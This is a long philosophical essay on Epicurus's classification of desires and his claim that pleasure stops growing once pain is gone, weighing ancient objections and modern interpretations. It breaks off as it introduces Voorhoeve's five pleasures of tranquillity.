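# Epicurus on the limits of desire and pleasure as a model of a satiable agent

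## Epicurus's goal of life and his three kinds of desire

Epicurus (341–270 BC) was a Greek philosopher who taught that pleasure is the goal of human life, and that the greatest pleasure is having no pain in the body and no fear in the mind. He founded a school in Athens, the Garden, and communities of his followers flourished for centuries after his death. He recommended plain food, few wants, good friends and staying out of politics, although the modern word "epicurean" suggests fine dining.

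Epicurus sorted desires into the natural and necessary, the natural but unnecessary, and the empty, which rest on a false belief and have no limit. He also held that once all pain has gone, pleasure can vary but cannot grow. On the face of it, a person who lived by these doctrines would have a satiable goal, meaning one that some outcome fulfils completely. But his wise man may instead be seeking as much tranquillity as he can get, or may value a complete life, which is hardly a quantity. All these readings draw on the same few pages of Greek, and how far we can rely on those pages depends on how they were transmitted.

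### Life and surviving texts

Epicurus grew up on Samos, an island where Athenian settlers held land, and came to Athens at eighteen. He later studied in Colophon, on the coast of what is now Turkey, under Nausiphanes, a follower of the atomist Democritus. He then taught in Mytilene and Lampsacus. In 307 or 306 BC he returned to Athens, where he bought the Garden and taught until he died, aged about seventy.

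Epicurus took from the atomists the view that everything consists of atoms and empty space, and he used this physics in his ethics. If the soul is a collection of atoms that scatter at death, nobody survives to suffer punishment. He thought the gods exist but take no interest in human affairs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epicurus* (2005), he saw the unacknowledged fear of death and punishment as the main cause of human anxiety, and anxiety as the source of extreme and irrational desires. A man's endless desire for money may therefore come from a mistaken belief about what happens when he dies. This is why Epicurus thought that nobody could get his desires in order without some natural science.

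Epicurus wrote a great deal, but almost all of it is lost. What survives of his ethics comes mainly from the tenth and last book of the *Lives of Eminent Philosophers* by Diogenes Laertius, who worked in the third century AD, some five hundred years after Epicurus's death. Diogenes copied out three of Epicurus's letters. One of them, the *Letter to Menoeceus*, summarises the ethics in a few pages; scholars cite it as LM, with the section numbers of Diogenes's book. The book ends with forty short maxims, the *Principal Doctrines* (in Greek *Kyriai Doxai*, hence KD). The letter and the maxims are available in English on the website Attalus and together take perhaps half an hour to read.

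Nobody knows who compiled the maxims. R. D. Hicks, in the notes to his edition of Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (1925), suggested that a faithful disciple may have put them together, but added that Epicurus may well have supplied the collection himself, since he wanted his pupils to learn summaries by heart. Anderson (2004), in *The Principal Doctrines of Epicurus*, gathers the ancient mentions of the collection, including a passage from the first century BC in which Cicero quotes from it as a work every Epicurean knows. Anderson also says that the numbers from 1 to 40 are a modern convenience and that an unknown hand wrote the explanatory notes embedded in the manuscripts. One of those notes, on KD 29, is important for the classification of desires.

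A second collection, the *Vatican Sayings* (VS), is less reliable. According to Epicurism.info's *The Vatican Sayings (Unabridged)*, it was found in 1888 in a fourteenth-century Vatican manuscript that also contains works by Marcus Aurelius and Epictetus. The collection's compiler and date are unknown. Several of the sayings repeat the *Principal Doctrines*, and some are certainly not by Epicurus. A Vatican saying is good supporting evidence when it agrees with the letter, but deserves more caution when no other text supports it.

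Later writers also report Epicurus's views. The Roman poet Lucretius explained Epicurean physics in his six-book poem *On the Nature of Things*, written in the first century BC. Most scholars think he followed Epicurus faithfully, but he largely leaves out the ethics. His contemporary Cicero explained the ethics at length in *On Moral Ends*, through an Epicurean character called Torquatus, and then attacked it. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epicurus*, Tim O'Keefe warns that Cicero and the later Platonist Plutarch were very hostile to Epicurus and may have distorted his views for their own purposes. This is a problem because Cicero often supplies arguments where Epicurus's own surviving words give only conclusions.

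The letter and the maxims are abridgements that Epicurus meant people to memorise. The detailed reasoning behind them is lost, so modern interpreters have to reconstruct it. In *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death* (2018), the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve supplies arguments for Epicurus's conclusions and does not claim that Epicurus held the resulting view in detail. Most other reconstructions also supply missing arguments, whether or not the interpreters acknowledge it.

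### The goal of life

Epicurus states the goal of life twice in the *Letter to Menoeceus* (LM). At LM 128 he says that whoever understands desire correctly will direct every choice toward health of the body and peace of mind, since this is the goal of the blessed life, and that we do everything in order to be free from pain and fear. At LM 131, replying to people who took him for a champion of debauchery, he says that by pleasure he means the state in which the body has no pain and the mind no trouble. He adds that this state comes from sober reasoning, not from drinking parties or expensive fish. The Greek term for freedom from bodily pain is *aponia*. Freedom of the mind from disturbance, above all from fear, is *ataraxia*, or tranquillity.

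The lines just after the first statement best support reading Epicurus as describing a satiable agent. Epicurus writes that once a person reaches this condition, "all the storm of the soul is stilled", because they no longer have to look for something they lack. He adds that we need pleasure only when its absence pains us.

A section later, at LM 129, Epicurus shifts to the language of weighing pleasures against pains. Because pleasure is our first and natural good, he says, we do not choose every pleasure. We pass over many when greater hardship would follow, and we put up with long pains when they lead to a greater pleasure. Someone who read only this passage might well think he was keeping a running total of pleasures and pains. The two passages are compatible, since a person can weigh pleasures and pains carefully until they reach their goal and then stop, but each supports a different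 interpretation.

Tranquillity matters more to Epicurus's goal than freedom from bodily pain. The body feels only what is happening to it now, but the mind also suffers over the past and the future, so Epicurus thought mental pains worse and mental pleasures greater, according to the life of him on Attalus. In *Vatican Sayings* 33, he says that the flesh demands to escape hunger, thirst and cold, and that whoever is free of these "and expects to remain so" might rival Zeus in happiness. The goal therefore includes a belief about the future, which food alone cannot provide.

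Epicurus classed both halves of the goal as static, or katastematic, pleasures, from a Greek word for a settled condition. A static pleasure is the pleasure of being in an untroubled, painless state, while a kinetic pleasure, or pleasure in motion, lies in an activity or a change. The evidence is a line from his lost book *On Choice*, which Diogenes Laertius quotes: peace of mind and freedom from pain are pleasures of rest, while joy and delight consist in motion and activity. Diogenes quotes it to show that Epicurus disagreed with the Cyrenaics, a rival school of hedonists who recognised only the pleasures of motion.

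The classicist Phillip Mitsis (1988), in *Pleasure, Happiness, and Desire*, explains the distinction between pleasure in motion and static pleasure with an example. Suppose someone is hungry and has both brown bread and white. Relieving the hunger by eating either one is a pleasure in motion. No longer being hungry afterward is a static pleasure. The two breads may taste different, but they lead to the same state, and on Mitsis's reading Epicurus thinks pleasure gives no reason to choose between them. Mitsis warns, on Epicurus's behalf, that a man who grows attached to white bread and comes to despise brown risks forgetting that the complete pleasure was not being hungry.

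Scholars disagree about which pleasures count as pleasures in motion and how much they matter. For Mitsis and O'Keefe, the standard case is the process of satisfying a desire, such as quenching a thirst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects them with unnecessary extras, such as agreeable smells and sounds, and excludes the relief of hunger and thirst. Mitsis thinks the wise man will have such pleasures but can give them no rational weight. Voorhoeve, following a suggestion by Gisela Striker, thinks Epicurus valued both these pleasures and the untroubled state, the latter partly because a person without fear or unmet needs can become absorbed in a conversation or a piece of cheese. Neither the *Letter to Menoeceus* nor the *Principal Doctrines* uses the terms for the two sorts of pleasure, so an interpretation that relies heavily on them has only Cicero and a few quoted lines as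 evidence.

### No middle state between pleasure and pain

Epicurus denied that there is a neutral state between pleasure and pain, though most people would say they spend a great deal of ordinary time in one. According to Cicero's report, translated by Mitsis, he held that the complete lack of pain, which some people take to be intermediate, is the highest pleasure, because anyone aware of his own condition must be in either pleasure or pain. O'Keefe's rationale is the simplest. Unfulfilled desires are painful, so a person with none is free of pain, and this steady state is the most pleasant one.

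Whether this is absurd depends on what pleasure is. If it is a feeling that varies in strength, as the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick assumed, then pleasure and pain lie on one scale, which must have a zero. Mitsis argues that for Epicurus, being in pleasure instead means having one's natural needs met, and that a need such as thirst is either met or not, with no third state.

Cicero objected to this too, on the ground that a natural need is not the same as a desire. Mitsis strengthens the objection with the case of a prisoner on hunger strike for a political cause, whose guards feed him by force. His body's need for food has been met, yet it would be very odd to say that he is now enjoying himself. Mitsis replies on Epicurus's behalf that happiness must be in our own power, so a person's attitude to his condition has to count as well as the condition itself. This answers the prisoner's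 case, but the test is then no longer the simple yes-or-no question about needs that made it plausible to deny a middle state.

Hunger can be mild or severe, and in KD 4 Epicurus distinguishes extreme pain, which is brief, from pain that barely outweighs pleasure, and says that long illnesses allow more pleasure than pain. So he cannot have thought that everyone short of the goal is equally badly off, or that a person with any pain at all has no pleasure. The surviving texts support only the claim that people can be nearer to or further from the goal, with no further degrees once they reach it. This upper limit was disputed in antiquity, and the arguments for and against it need separate treatment.

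### The three kinds of desire

If the goal is to have no unmet need and no fear, how hard it is to reach depends largely on what a person wants. This is why Epicurus classifies desires in LM 127, just before he states the goal. Some desires are natural and others are empty (also translated "vain" or "groundless"). Of the natural desires, some are necessary and others merely natural. Of the necessary ones, some are necessary for happiness, some for the body's freedom from discomfort, and some for life itself.

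Epicurus gives the same division in one sentence of the *Principal Doctrines*, KD 29, which describes the empty desires as neither natural nor necessary and as arising from empty opinion. In the Greek text on monadnock.net, the words for "necessary, others natural and" are in angle brackets, which mark editors' restorations. Without those words, the maxim would mention only two kinds of desire, natural but unnecessary ones and empty ones. The restoration is safe, since the letter and the ancient note on the maxim both include all three kinds.

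The standard examples come from that note, whose author is unknown. Desires that end pain, such as the desire for drink when one is thirsty, are natural and necessary. Desires that only vary pleasure without removing pain, such as the desire for expensive food, are natural but unnecessary. Desires for crowns and for statues in one's honour are neither natural nor necessary (Attalus has "crowns" where Anderson has "kingship").

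Epicurus gives no examples of which desires are necessary for life, for bodily ease or for happiness, so any allocation is partly guesswork. Food and drink keep us alive. Clothing and shelter are the obvious candidates for bodily ease, since VS 33 lists cold beside hunger and thirst. The likeliest candidates for happiness are friendship and a correct understanding of nature. According to KD 27, friendship is by far the greatest of the things wisdom provides for a happy life, and according to KD 12, nobody can get rid of fear without understanding nature correctly. Voorhoeve includes both in his list of necessary objects, along with food, water, shelter and clothing.

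| Kind of desire | Examples | What happens if it goes unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Natural and necessary, for life | food, drink | hunger, thirst, eventually death |
| Natural and necessary, for bodily ease | clothing, shelter | cold and discomfort |
| Natural and necessary, for happiness | friendship, understanding of nature and death | fear |
| Natural but unnecessary | costly food, fine clothes, sex | no pain, so long as no false belief is involved |
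| Empty | immortality, boundless wealth, crowns, statues | distress, which the false belief causes |

The Epicurean minimum is a good deal larger than its reputation suggests, because it includes the desires needed for happiness. Epicurus says that bread and water give the greatest pleasure to someone who needs them (LM 131), but that person also needs reliable friends and some grasp of atomism. Epicurus did not treat going without as a virtue. He says that simple living has its limit too, and that someone who ignores it goes as far wrong as someone who lives extravagantly (VS 63). He recommends being content with little because we may not always have much, and because people enjoy luxury most when they need it least (LM 130).

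Epicurus accepts unnecessary natural desires on certain conditions. Vatican Saying (VS) 21 recommends satisfying the necessary desires and also the bodily ones that do us no harm. In VS 51, the writer addresses a correspondent who is reportedly strongly inclined to sex. He tells him to do as he likes provided that he breaks no law, upsets no established custom, harms no neighbour, injures no part of his own body and wastes none of his property, but adds that it is impossible to avoid violating at least one of these conditions. Voorhoeve distinguishes several policies toward such desires. One can avoid ever acquiring them, as a childless person avoids the anxieties of wanting a child to thrive. One can let them fade, as with a longing for an unsuitable lover. Or one can keep them without being strongly attached to them, which is how Epicurus seems to have regarded a taste for good food.

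According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, empty desires, by contrast, are for things that either cannot exist for human beings, such as immortality, or meet no real need, such as statues. A person who wants great wealth usually wants security, but wealth cannot provide the security he has in mind, so no amount of it will satisfy the desire. Epicurus says in VS 59 that the belly can be satisfied, contrary to what people suppose, but the false belief that it needs endless filling cannot.

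### How to sort a desire

Epicurus nowhere sets out a procedure for classifying a desire, but scattered maxims contain the makings of one.

The first question in classifying a desire is whether going without would hurt. Epicurus says in KD 26 that desires which bring no pain when unsatisfied are not necessary, and that we can easily drop them when their objects are hard to get or likely to do harm. All necessary desires therefore hurt when unsatisfied, but so do many empty ones. A politician who loses an election, for example, suffers, sometimes dreadfully. Epicurus cannot have believed, then, that every desire whose frustration hurts is necessary.

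To classify a desire, one has to look at where the pain of not satisfying it comes from. Thirst hurts whatever the thirsty man believes, but a politician's pain at not holding office depends on his thinking that he needs it. Epicurus expected pain of the second kind to go when the belief goes. Voorhoeve notes how much this assumes about human psychology: that desires and emotions will, after some practice, fall into line with our beliefs once we have exposed the false ones and keep their falsity in view. It is reasonable to doubt this, since people can go on craving things they know to be worthless. The classification requires only that a false belief causes the pain, while the cure also requires that the pain end when the belief is corrected.

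Ease of supply also helps distinguish natural desires from empty ones. In KD 15 Epicurus says that the wealth nature requires is limited and easy to get, whereas the wealth that empty opinions call for extends to infinity. The Epicurean Diogenes of Oenoanda, who had the school's teachings carved on a public wall in Asia Minor about five centuries later, agrees. In the translation of his *Epicurean Inscription* (1992), the wants of the body are "small and easy to obtain", and the soul drags the body after unnecessary things. Ease of supply can't define natural desires, since food is hard to get in a famine and hunger doesn't then become an empty desire. Voorhoeve sensibly limits the claim to people in moderately fortunate circumstances, in a reasonably stable society with a basic level of economic development. Within those limits, someone who always finds what he wants just out of reach has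 reason to suspect that his desire is empty.

VS 71 combines these considerations in a question to ask of every desire: what will happen to me if I get what I desire, and what if I do not? The second half is the test in KD 26. The first half adds the troubles that can come with satisfying a desire. Epicurus also addresses these in KD 8, where he says that no pleasure is bad in itself but that the means to some pleasures bring troubles many times greater. Mitsis thinks Epicurus meant people to scrutinize every choice this way as it comes, and expected this constant scrutiny to produce calm confidence rather than the fretting modern critics would expect.

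Epicurus's classification applies to desires, and desires of different kinds can have the same object. In KD 30, the key text, he says that some natural desires cause no pain when unmet, yet people pursue them with intense effort. Such desires arise from empty opinion, and if they do not dissolve, human foolishness is to blame and not the nature of the desires. A hungry man who eats the fish in front of him is satisfying a necessary desire. A man who enjoys fish when a friend serves it, and is just as content with bread the next day, has a natural but unnecessary desire. If he cannot enjoy his bread for thinking about fish, or feels humiliated when he has no fish to offer a guest, his desire now involves an empty opinion.

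Interpreters differ over how to describe this last man. Martha Nussbaum treats "natural" and "empty" as exclusive labels, since an empty desire depends on false belief and a natural one does not. Voorhoeve objects that KD 30 refers to *natural* desires that originate in empty opinion, so a desire can be natural, unnecessary and empty at once. His example is fine clothing, which a person can want without error, as a lovely way of being clothed, or because they think it unacceptable to appear in anything less than the latest fashion. The wording of KD 30 favours Voorhoeve. The labels make little difference to whether a desire has a limit, since on either account a limitless desire is limitless because of what the person believes.

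Money is a better example of this than food because it is easier to count. Suppose a month's bread costs thirty coins and three men want money.

The baker's customer wants thirty coins to buy food. This desire is limited, and it is necessary because without the coins he will go hungry, whatever he believes. He may also want somewhat more to save for the winter, and Epicurus had no objection to that. In the account of the wise man on Attalus, the wise man looks after his property, provides for the future and earns money when in need, though only by his wisdom.

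The host wants fifty more coins to buy fish and wine for a dinner. This desire is also for a definite amount. Epicurus would tell him that if he does not get the coins, he can serve bread and cheese and the evening will be no worse, so his desire is natural but unnecessary. If he comes to think that a dinner without fish would disgrace him, his desire for the same fifty coins becomes empty. The amount he wants will then probably grow, since he will want each dinner to outdo the last.

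The worrier wants enough money that nothing bad can ever happen to him, and no amount is enough for that. He need not be greedy, but he expects money to do something it cannot. According to VS 31, we all live in a city without walls when it comes to death, and KD 13 adds that protection from other people is useless to someone who still dreads the heavens and the underworld. The question in VS 71 is what will happen if he gets what he wants and what will happen if he does not. If he gets his fortune, he will very likely have spent years in servitude to crowds or kings, which VS 67 describes as the way to riches, and he will still be afraid. If he does not get it, he will still be afraid but will have kept those years. Yet his distress at being poor is real, so the pain test alone would have classed his desire as necessary. Epicurus did allow, in KD 14, that wealth provides safety from other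 people up to a point, though how far that concession goes is harder to determine.

### Utility, maximisers and satisficers

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among options, can state the difference between these men exactly. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers need not measure any feeling. For the baker's customer, ignoring his savings, the number might be one for each coin up to thirty, and thirty for any larger sum. For the worrier, it might be one for each coin, without limit. When the outcome of a choice is uncertain, its *expected utility* is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Suppose both men can choose between thirty coins for certain and a fair coin toss that gives them either a hundred coins or ten. The certain sum has a utility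 of 30 for each of them. The gamble has an expected utility of 20 for the customer (half of 30 plus half of 10) and 55 for the worrier (half of 100 plus half of 10), so the customer should refuse it and the worrier should accept. A *maximiser* always takes the option with the highest expected utility. Both men are maximisers if they choose this way, even though thirty coins fully meet the customer's goal and do little towards the worrier's. A *satisficer* accepts any option that is good enough by a set standard. If the customer were a satisficer content with an expected utility of 20, he could take either the thirty coins or the gamble, and his rule would not determine which. Epicurus had none of these concepts. He tells Menoeceus to weigh advantages against disadvantages, but Mitsis finds the surviving evidence on how the weighing works extraordinarily slim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of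 Philosophy gives the function of the Epicurean mind as "to maximize pleasure and minimize pain", using "maximize" in its everyday sense. Whether the wise man is a maximiser in the technical sense is still to be argued.

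## Why pleasure stops growing when pain is gone, and who denied it

The baker's customer wants only as many coins as a month's bread costs. Epicurus made the stronger claim that pleasure itself has a limit. He says in KD 3 that pleasure is greatest when all pain has gone, and in KD 18 that once the pain of want has gone, bodily pleasure only varies and no longer grows. A man who has eaten his fill of bread therefore has as much bodily pleasure as anyone can have. If he then eats a honey cake, his pleasure changes but does not increase.

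In the rest of KD 18, Epicurus sets a limit for the mind's pleasure. Food and warmth bring the body to its limit, but the mind has to reach its own by reasoning. In the classicist Konstan's translation (*Epicurean Happiness*, 2012), it does so by thinking through the things that caused its greatest fears.

### Torquatus's argument

The maxims contain no argument for the ceiling. The fullest surviving one comes from Torquatus in Cicero's *On Moral Ends* (in Latin *De Finibus*), in a passage that scholars cite as 1.37–39. Wolfsdorf (2009), in an article on a fragment of *On Choice*, translates the core of it. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

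1. Whatever we rejoice in is a pleasure, and whatever distresses us is a pain.
2. When pain leaves us completely, we rejoice in the very fact of being free from it.
3. So freedom from all pain is itself pleasure.
4. There is no middle state between pleasure and pain.
5. So as pain goes, pleasure takes its place.
6. Once all pain has gone, no pain remains for pleasure to replace.
7. So pleasure is then at its greatest, and afterwards it can only vary.

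Torquatus leaves step 6 unstated, but his conclusion needs it.

The argument depends mainly on step 3. If freedom from pain is a neutral condition, as most people would say, then removing pain only brings a person up to zero, and any enjoyment after that is a gain. Torquatus also needs a stronger version of step 3 than he has argued for. Steps 1 and 2 show at most that freedom from pain is one pleasure among many. A warm bath is a pleasure too, but that doesn't show that a man in a bath could not be enjoying himself more. To show that pleasure has a limit, Torquatus has to assume that pleasure simply consists in being free from pain, so that the only way to have more of it is to have less pain. Konstan explains why Epicurus might have thought so. If pain is a lack and pleasure is its true opposite, then pleasure is a state of having enough, and it cannot grow once nothing is lacking.

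Another doubt about step 2 is that delight in being free of pain fades. A man whose toothache stopped this morning is delighted, but in a month he will not think about his teeth. Plato had already argued in the *Republic* that sick people who say nothing is more pleasant than health are misled by contrast, like people who have never seen white and are impressed by grey because they see it next to black. Epicurus's answer seems to have been that the delight lasts if a person keeps the escape in mind. Wolfsdorf's *Epicurus on the Telos of the Mind* (*telos* is Greek for goal or end) cites a report by Plutarch that Epicurus thought the good arises from escaping something bad and from remembering the escape, reasoning about it and being grateful for it. Some people could probably keep this up for years. I would not expect most people to manage it, and Epicurus did recommend daily practice.

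Torquatus also answers a Stoic counterexample. People in Athens associated a statue of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, seated with one hand stretched out, with an argument of his. Your hand, as it is now, wants nothing, but it would want pleasure if pleasure were the good, so pleasure is not the good. Torquatus thinks this works against the Cyrenaics, who recognize only pleasures of motion, because nothing is stirring the hand. He thinks it fails against Epicurus, because a hand that feels no pain already has pleasure and therefore wants nothing. The two sides agree about how the hand feels but disagree about whether to call it pleasure, so examining the hand more closely would not settle the dispute.

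### Plato's case that pleasure has no limit

Epicurus had a good reason to want pleasure to have a limit. Plato, who died a few years before Epicurus was born, had argued that it has none and had used this against hedonists.

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles, an ambitious Athenian, says that the happy man lets his desires grow as large as possible and then satisfies them. Socrates asks him to imagine two men, each with many jars to fill with wine, honey and milk, all of which are hard to get. One man has sound jars, fills them, and can then relax. The other has leaking jars and must keep filling them night and day, or suffer badly. Callicles prefers the second man's life. Once the jars are full, he says, there is no more pleasure, and their owner lives like a stone. Socrates replies that a large flow in requires a large flow out, and asks whether a man lives happily if he spends his whole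 life itching and scratching as much as he likes.

In the later *Philebus*, Socrates asks whether pleasure has a limit or belongs with things like heat and cold, which can always be greater or less. Philebus, the hedonist, answers that pleasure is unlimited and could not be wholly good otherwise. Socrates has already got agreement that the good must be complete and leave whoever has it needing nothing else, so something that always has room for more is a poor candidate for the good. He later argues that if pleasure is the process of filling a lack, it exists for the sake of the resulting fullness, which has the better claim to be good.

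Arenson (2009), in *Pleasure and the Absence of Pain*, follows Boris Nikolsky in reading KD 18 as a reply to the leaking jars. Plato's followers could argue that if pleasure lies in satisfying desires, and being satisfied is neutral, a hedonist ought to keep stirring up desires and never fully satisfy them. According to Konstan, the Cyrenaics more or less accepted this and recommended cultivating desires to enjoy satisfying them. Epicurus held instead that being satisfied is pleasant, so the man with full jars has all the pleasure that Callicles was chasing.

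This reply is clever because it lets a hedonist agree with Plato that the good must be complete. It also shows that Epicurus needed pleasure to have a limit for reasons unrelated to how pleasure feels. He may still have been right that it has one, but his need for a limit is a reason to check carefully whether he had independent evidence.

### The ancient objections

The Christian writer Clement of Alexandria, quoted in Voorhoeve's *The Pleasures of Tranquillity* (2022), reports that the Cyrenaics called Epicurus's painless state "the condition of a dead man". Callicles had already made a similar joke when Socrates mentioned the view that people who need nothing are happy. He replied that stones and corpses would then be happiest of all. The objection is serious because, if the greatest pleasure is just the absence of pain and fear, a corpse has it. Epicurus can hardly deny that a corpse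 is free of both, since he says that death takes away all feeling.

Epicurus made consciousness a condition of anything good or bad (LM 124), so a corpse cannot have the highest pleasure. But this condition does not exclude a man who sits awake all day looking at a wall, without pain, fear or interest. To answer that case we need Wolfsdorf's account of the goal, which relies on a fragment of Epicurus's lost book *On the Goal*. In the fragment, Epicurus says that the highest and most secure joy, for people able to reason it out, lies in a healthy condition of the body and a trustworthy expectation that it will continue. Wolfsdorf adds gratitude for past goods. He suggests that negative words such as "untroubled" and "painless" dominate the surviving texts because those texts are summaries meant to cure people of fears, whereas *On the Goal* was perhaps written to defend the theory against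 rivals.

I think this answers the case of the man looking at the wall, who has no reasoned confidence and nothing he is grateful for. But while the goal is now a more convincing description of a pleasant life, it is harder to see why nothing could improve on it. Freedom from pain has an obvious upper limit, but confidence and gratitude have no obvious one, since a person can be more or less confident about his health and more or less grateful to his friends.

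Cicero objects that Epicurus uses one word for two things. In the second book of *On Moral Ends*, Torquatus agrees that drinking is a pleasure for a thirsty man, but says that having quenched one's thirst is a quite different kind of pleasure, since the first is in motion and the second is static. Cicero replies that everybody who speaks Greek or Latin means by pleasure a delightful stirring of the senses. Hieronymus of Rhodes, a philosopher of the third century BC, thought the highest good was the absence of pain and did not call it pleasure. Aristippus, the founder of the Cyrenaics, thought the highest good was pleasure, by which he meant delight. Cicero thinks Epicurus could have followed either of them, or could have had two highest goods, but should not have treated the two as one.

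Cicero also quoted an embarrassing passage from *On the Goal*, in which Epicurus wrote that he did not know how to conceive of the good without the pleasures of taste, sex, hearing and the sight of beautiful forms. Someone who thought painlessness was the highest good should have known what would be left. Cicero also challenged the Epicurean argument that pleasure must be the good because newborn animals seek it before anyone can corrupt them. He asked whether a crying infant wants the static kind of pleasure or the kind in motion.

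The objection is more damaging to Epicurus's limit on pleasure than Cicero says. If the two pleasures differ in kind, it is unclear what Epicurus could mean by calling one greater. John Cooper, whom Arenson discusses, points out that it would make no sense to say that one thing *varies* another of a different kind.

Defenders of Epicurus have to find something that the two kinds of pleasure share. Wolfsdorf says that both are free from pain, and that for Epicurus this is what makes them pleasures. Arenson says that both are related to the healthy working of the body and mind. Cooper thinks there is only one kind of pleasure, which Epicurus's two labels sort by what we are enjoying. Wolfsdorf takes the quotation to mean that the pleasures of the senses reveal the healthy condition they depend on. Lucretius gives a good example when he explains why things that normally taste pleasant are bitter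 to someone with a fever. Cicero also left out the next part of the passage, which he translates in the *Tusculan Disputations*. There Epicurus says that a joyful mind is one that hopes to enjoy all these things without any pain mixed in, which is much closer to the official doctrine. The infant is less of a problem than Cicero thought, since an infant crying for milk wants its hunger to stop.

These replies make Epicurus consistent, but they would not have satisfied Cicero, because he refuses to use the word "pleasure" for what the two pleasures share on Wolfsdorf's account. Cicero does overstate his case about ordinary speech, since, as A. A. Long points out, English speakers naturally talk of *enjoying* good health. Still, most people would not call an afternoon pleasant merely because they felt no pain.

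Plutarch makes two objections in *A Pleasant Life Impossible*, one of which is that freedom from pain is too low a goal. He says that the cleverer animals, once they are fed and out of danger, sing, swim, glide about and mimic sounds for fun, as though escaping harm had only cleared the way for something better. This is an effective argument against people who appeal to the behaviour of animals. Humans have the pleasures of study and honourable action, which he thinks come from the mind itself, involve no pain and leave no regret.

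Epicurus could reply that a fed animal plays without *needing* to. At LM 128 he denies only that an untroubled creature has to look for something it lacks. One could also say, following Cooper, that we experience our own good condition by using our capacities, so singing is just what being well is like for a bird. That seems plausible to me, but it commits an Epicurean to saying that a healthy bird that sings has no more pleasure than a healthy bird that is quiet. Plutarch would reject this ceiling on pleasure.

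He also argues that nobody could ever reach the goal, because a person may often be healthy but can never be confident of staying healthy. Cicero similarly objects to Metrodorus, Epicurus's closest associate, that such a good could be taken from you tonight. Arenson answers that Epicurus never promised control over the future, which Epicurus says is neither wholly ours nor wholly not ours (LM 127). Epicurus did offer ways to limit the damage, such as getting used to simple food. Voorhoeve gives a more precise answer. A calm person can live with a small risk of serious harm, so tranquillity requires a reasonable belief that the risk is below the level at which one starts to worry, and that level varies from person to person.

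### The dispute over pleasure in motion

Cicero's objection depends on the division of pleasures that he has Torquatus present, and modern scholars disagree about whether he got it right. For example, a hungry man eats bread until he is full, then eats a honey cake and listens to a flute. Nearly everyone agrees that being full is a static pleasure. The dispute is about how to classify the pleasure of eating the bread and the pleasures of the cake and flute.

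In Cicero's text, Torquatus counts quenching thirst as a pleasure in motion. A few lines later, Cicero describes pleasures in motion as sweet stirrings of the senses that vary our pleasure after pain has gone. David Sedley accepts both descriptions. Arenson thinks these are quite different pleasures and that Cicero confused them, since he would certainly have complained about the inconsistency if he had noticed it.

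She holds that pleasure in motion is the perceived return of the body or mind to healthy working, as when one eats the bread. The pleasures of the cake and the flute are static, because the palate or the ear is simply working well and no lack is being filled. Her best evidence is a passage in which Lucretius says that pain occurs when some force disturbs the particles in our flesh, and pleasure when they return to their places. She also notes that the writers who report the doctrine of KD 18 use "pleasure" in the singular, which suggests that the pleasure that varies is the same one that has stopped growing. The fragment of *On Choice* is a problem for her view, because Epicurus names joy there as a pleasure in motion. Joy does not look much like a restoration, and elsewhere he treats it as part of tranquillity. She replies that he once used joy to restore his peace of mind, when he was dying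 in great pain and set against it the memory of conversations with a friend, but she admits that her explanation is hazy.

Konstan and Wolfsdorf take the opposite view of the cake and the flute, which they consider typical pleasures in motion, pleasant extras that satisfy no need. Konstan no longer thinks that pleasure in motion is the process of satisfying a need. He and Wolfsdorf disagree about why eating bread is pleasant while one is still hungry. Konstan thinks the eater enjoys the static pleasure of the part of his stomach that is already full, while the empty part still hurts, and that this pleasure grows until no part hurts. Wolfsdorf thinks the eater enjoys the taste, in a palate that was never in pain, while his other organs recover.

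Those who deny that relieving hunger is a pleasure also have good evidence. In the second sentence of KD 3, Epicurus says that wherever pleasure is present, pain is absent for as long as the pleasure lasts. This is awkward if relieving hunger is a pleasure, because there must still be some hunger to relieve. Arenson answers that the eater does not notice his hunger while he is relieving it. Lucretius seems to support her elsewhere, but he also says that the pleasure of taste is confined to the palate and ends once the food has gone down the throat. Wolfsdorf concedes that Torquatus's words about quenching thirst more naturally refer to the relief of thirst than to the taste of the drink, but he rejects that reading because of what comes next in Cicero.

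| | Bread when hungry | Cake or flute when full | Why pleasure stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arenson | in motion: a return to health | static: part of the body working well | health is restored, and cake and music are forms of it |
| Konstan | static, and growing as the stomach fills | in motion: a surplus | no lack is left, and the surplus does not count |
| Wolfsdorf | in motion in the palate; static as the other organs recover | in motion | pleasure exists only within the bounds of painlessness |

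The limit on pleasure is easiest to defend on Arenson's reading. A restoration cannot go beyond complete restoration, and the pleasure of eating a cake adds nothing to the full state because it is one of the forms that state takes. A rather odd consequence is that a starving man who tastes a honey cake has the highest kind of pleasure in his palate, so the limit can only apply to the whole person.

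Konstan's reading leaves the limit on pleasure more open to objection. He calls the extras pure surplus, lesser pleasures that we can take or leave without any loss of contentment. But a sceptic will want to add them to the total, since they are still pleasures. Konstan answers that Epicurus was not keeping a total, and that pleasure for him is a state and not a quantity to maximise. That may be right, although KD 3 is about the "magnitude" of pleasures.

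Wolfsdorf reads the limit of pleasure in KD 3 as a boundary rather than a maximum. The Greek word, *horos*, can mean a boundary as well as a limit. He allows that some pleasures feel more intense than others and says that they remain pleasures as long as they stay within the boundary of freedom from pain. On this account, the flute may well produce a stronger feeling than silence, but Epicurus denies that anything outside the boundary, such as a thrill that brings anxiety with it, counts as pleasure.

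I do not think the surviving evidence settles the dispute. Arenson has the plainer reading of the exchange about thirst, and Konstan and Wolfsdorf have the more usual reading of KD 18. The dispute matters less for the limit on pleasure, because everyone in it has to say that the cake varies pleasure without increasing it, and sorting pleasures into classes does not explain why.

### Voorhoeve's five pleasures

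Someone might accept all this and still wonder what is enjoyable about tranquillity. The economist Ken Binmore, who admires Epicurus, doubted that tranquillity automatically brings bliss. Voorhoeve (2022) gives the fullest modern reply, finding five pleasures in the tranquil life.

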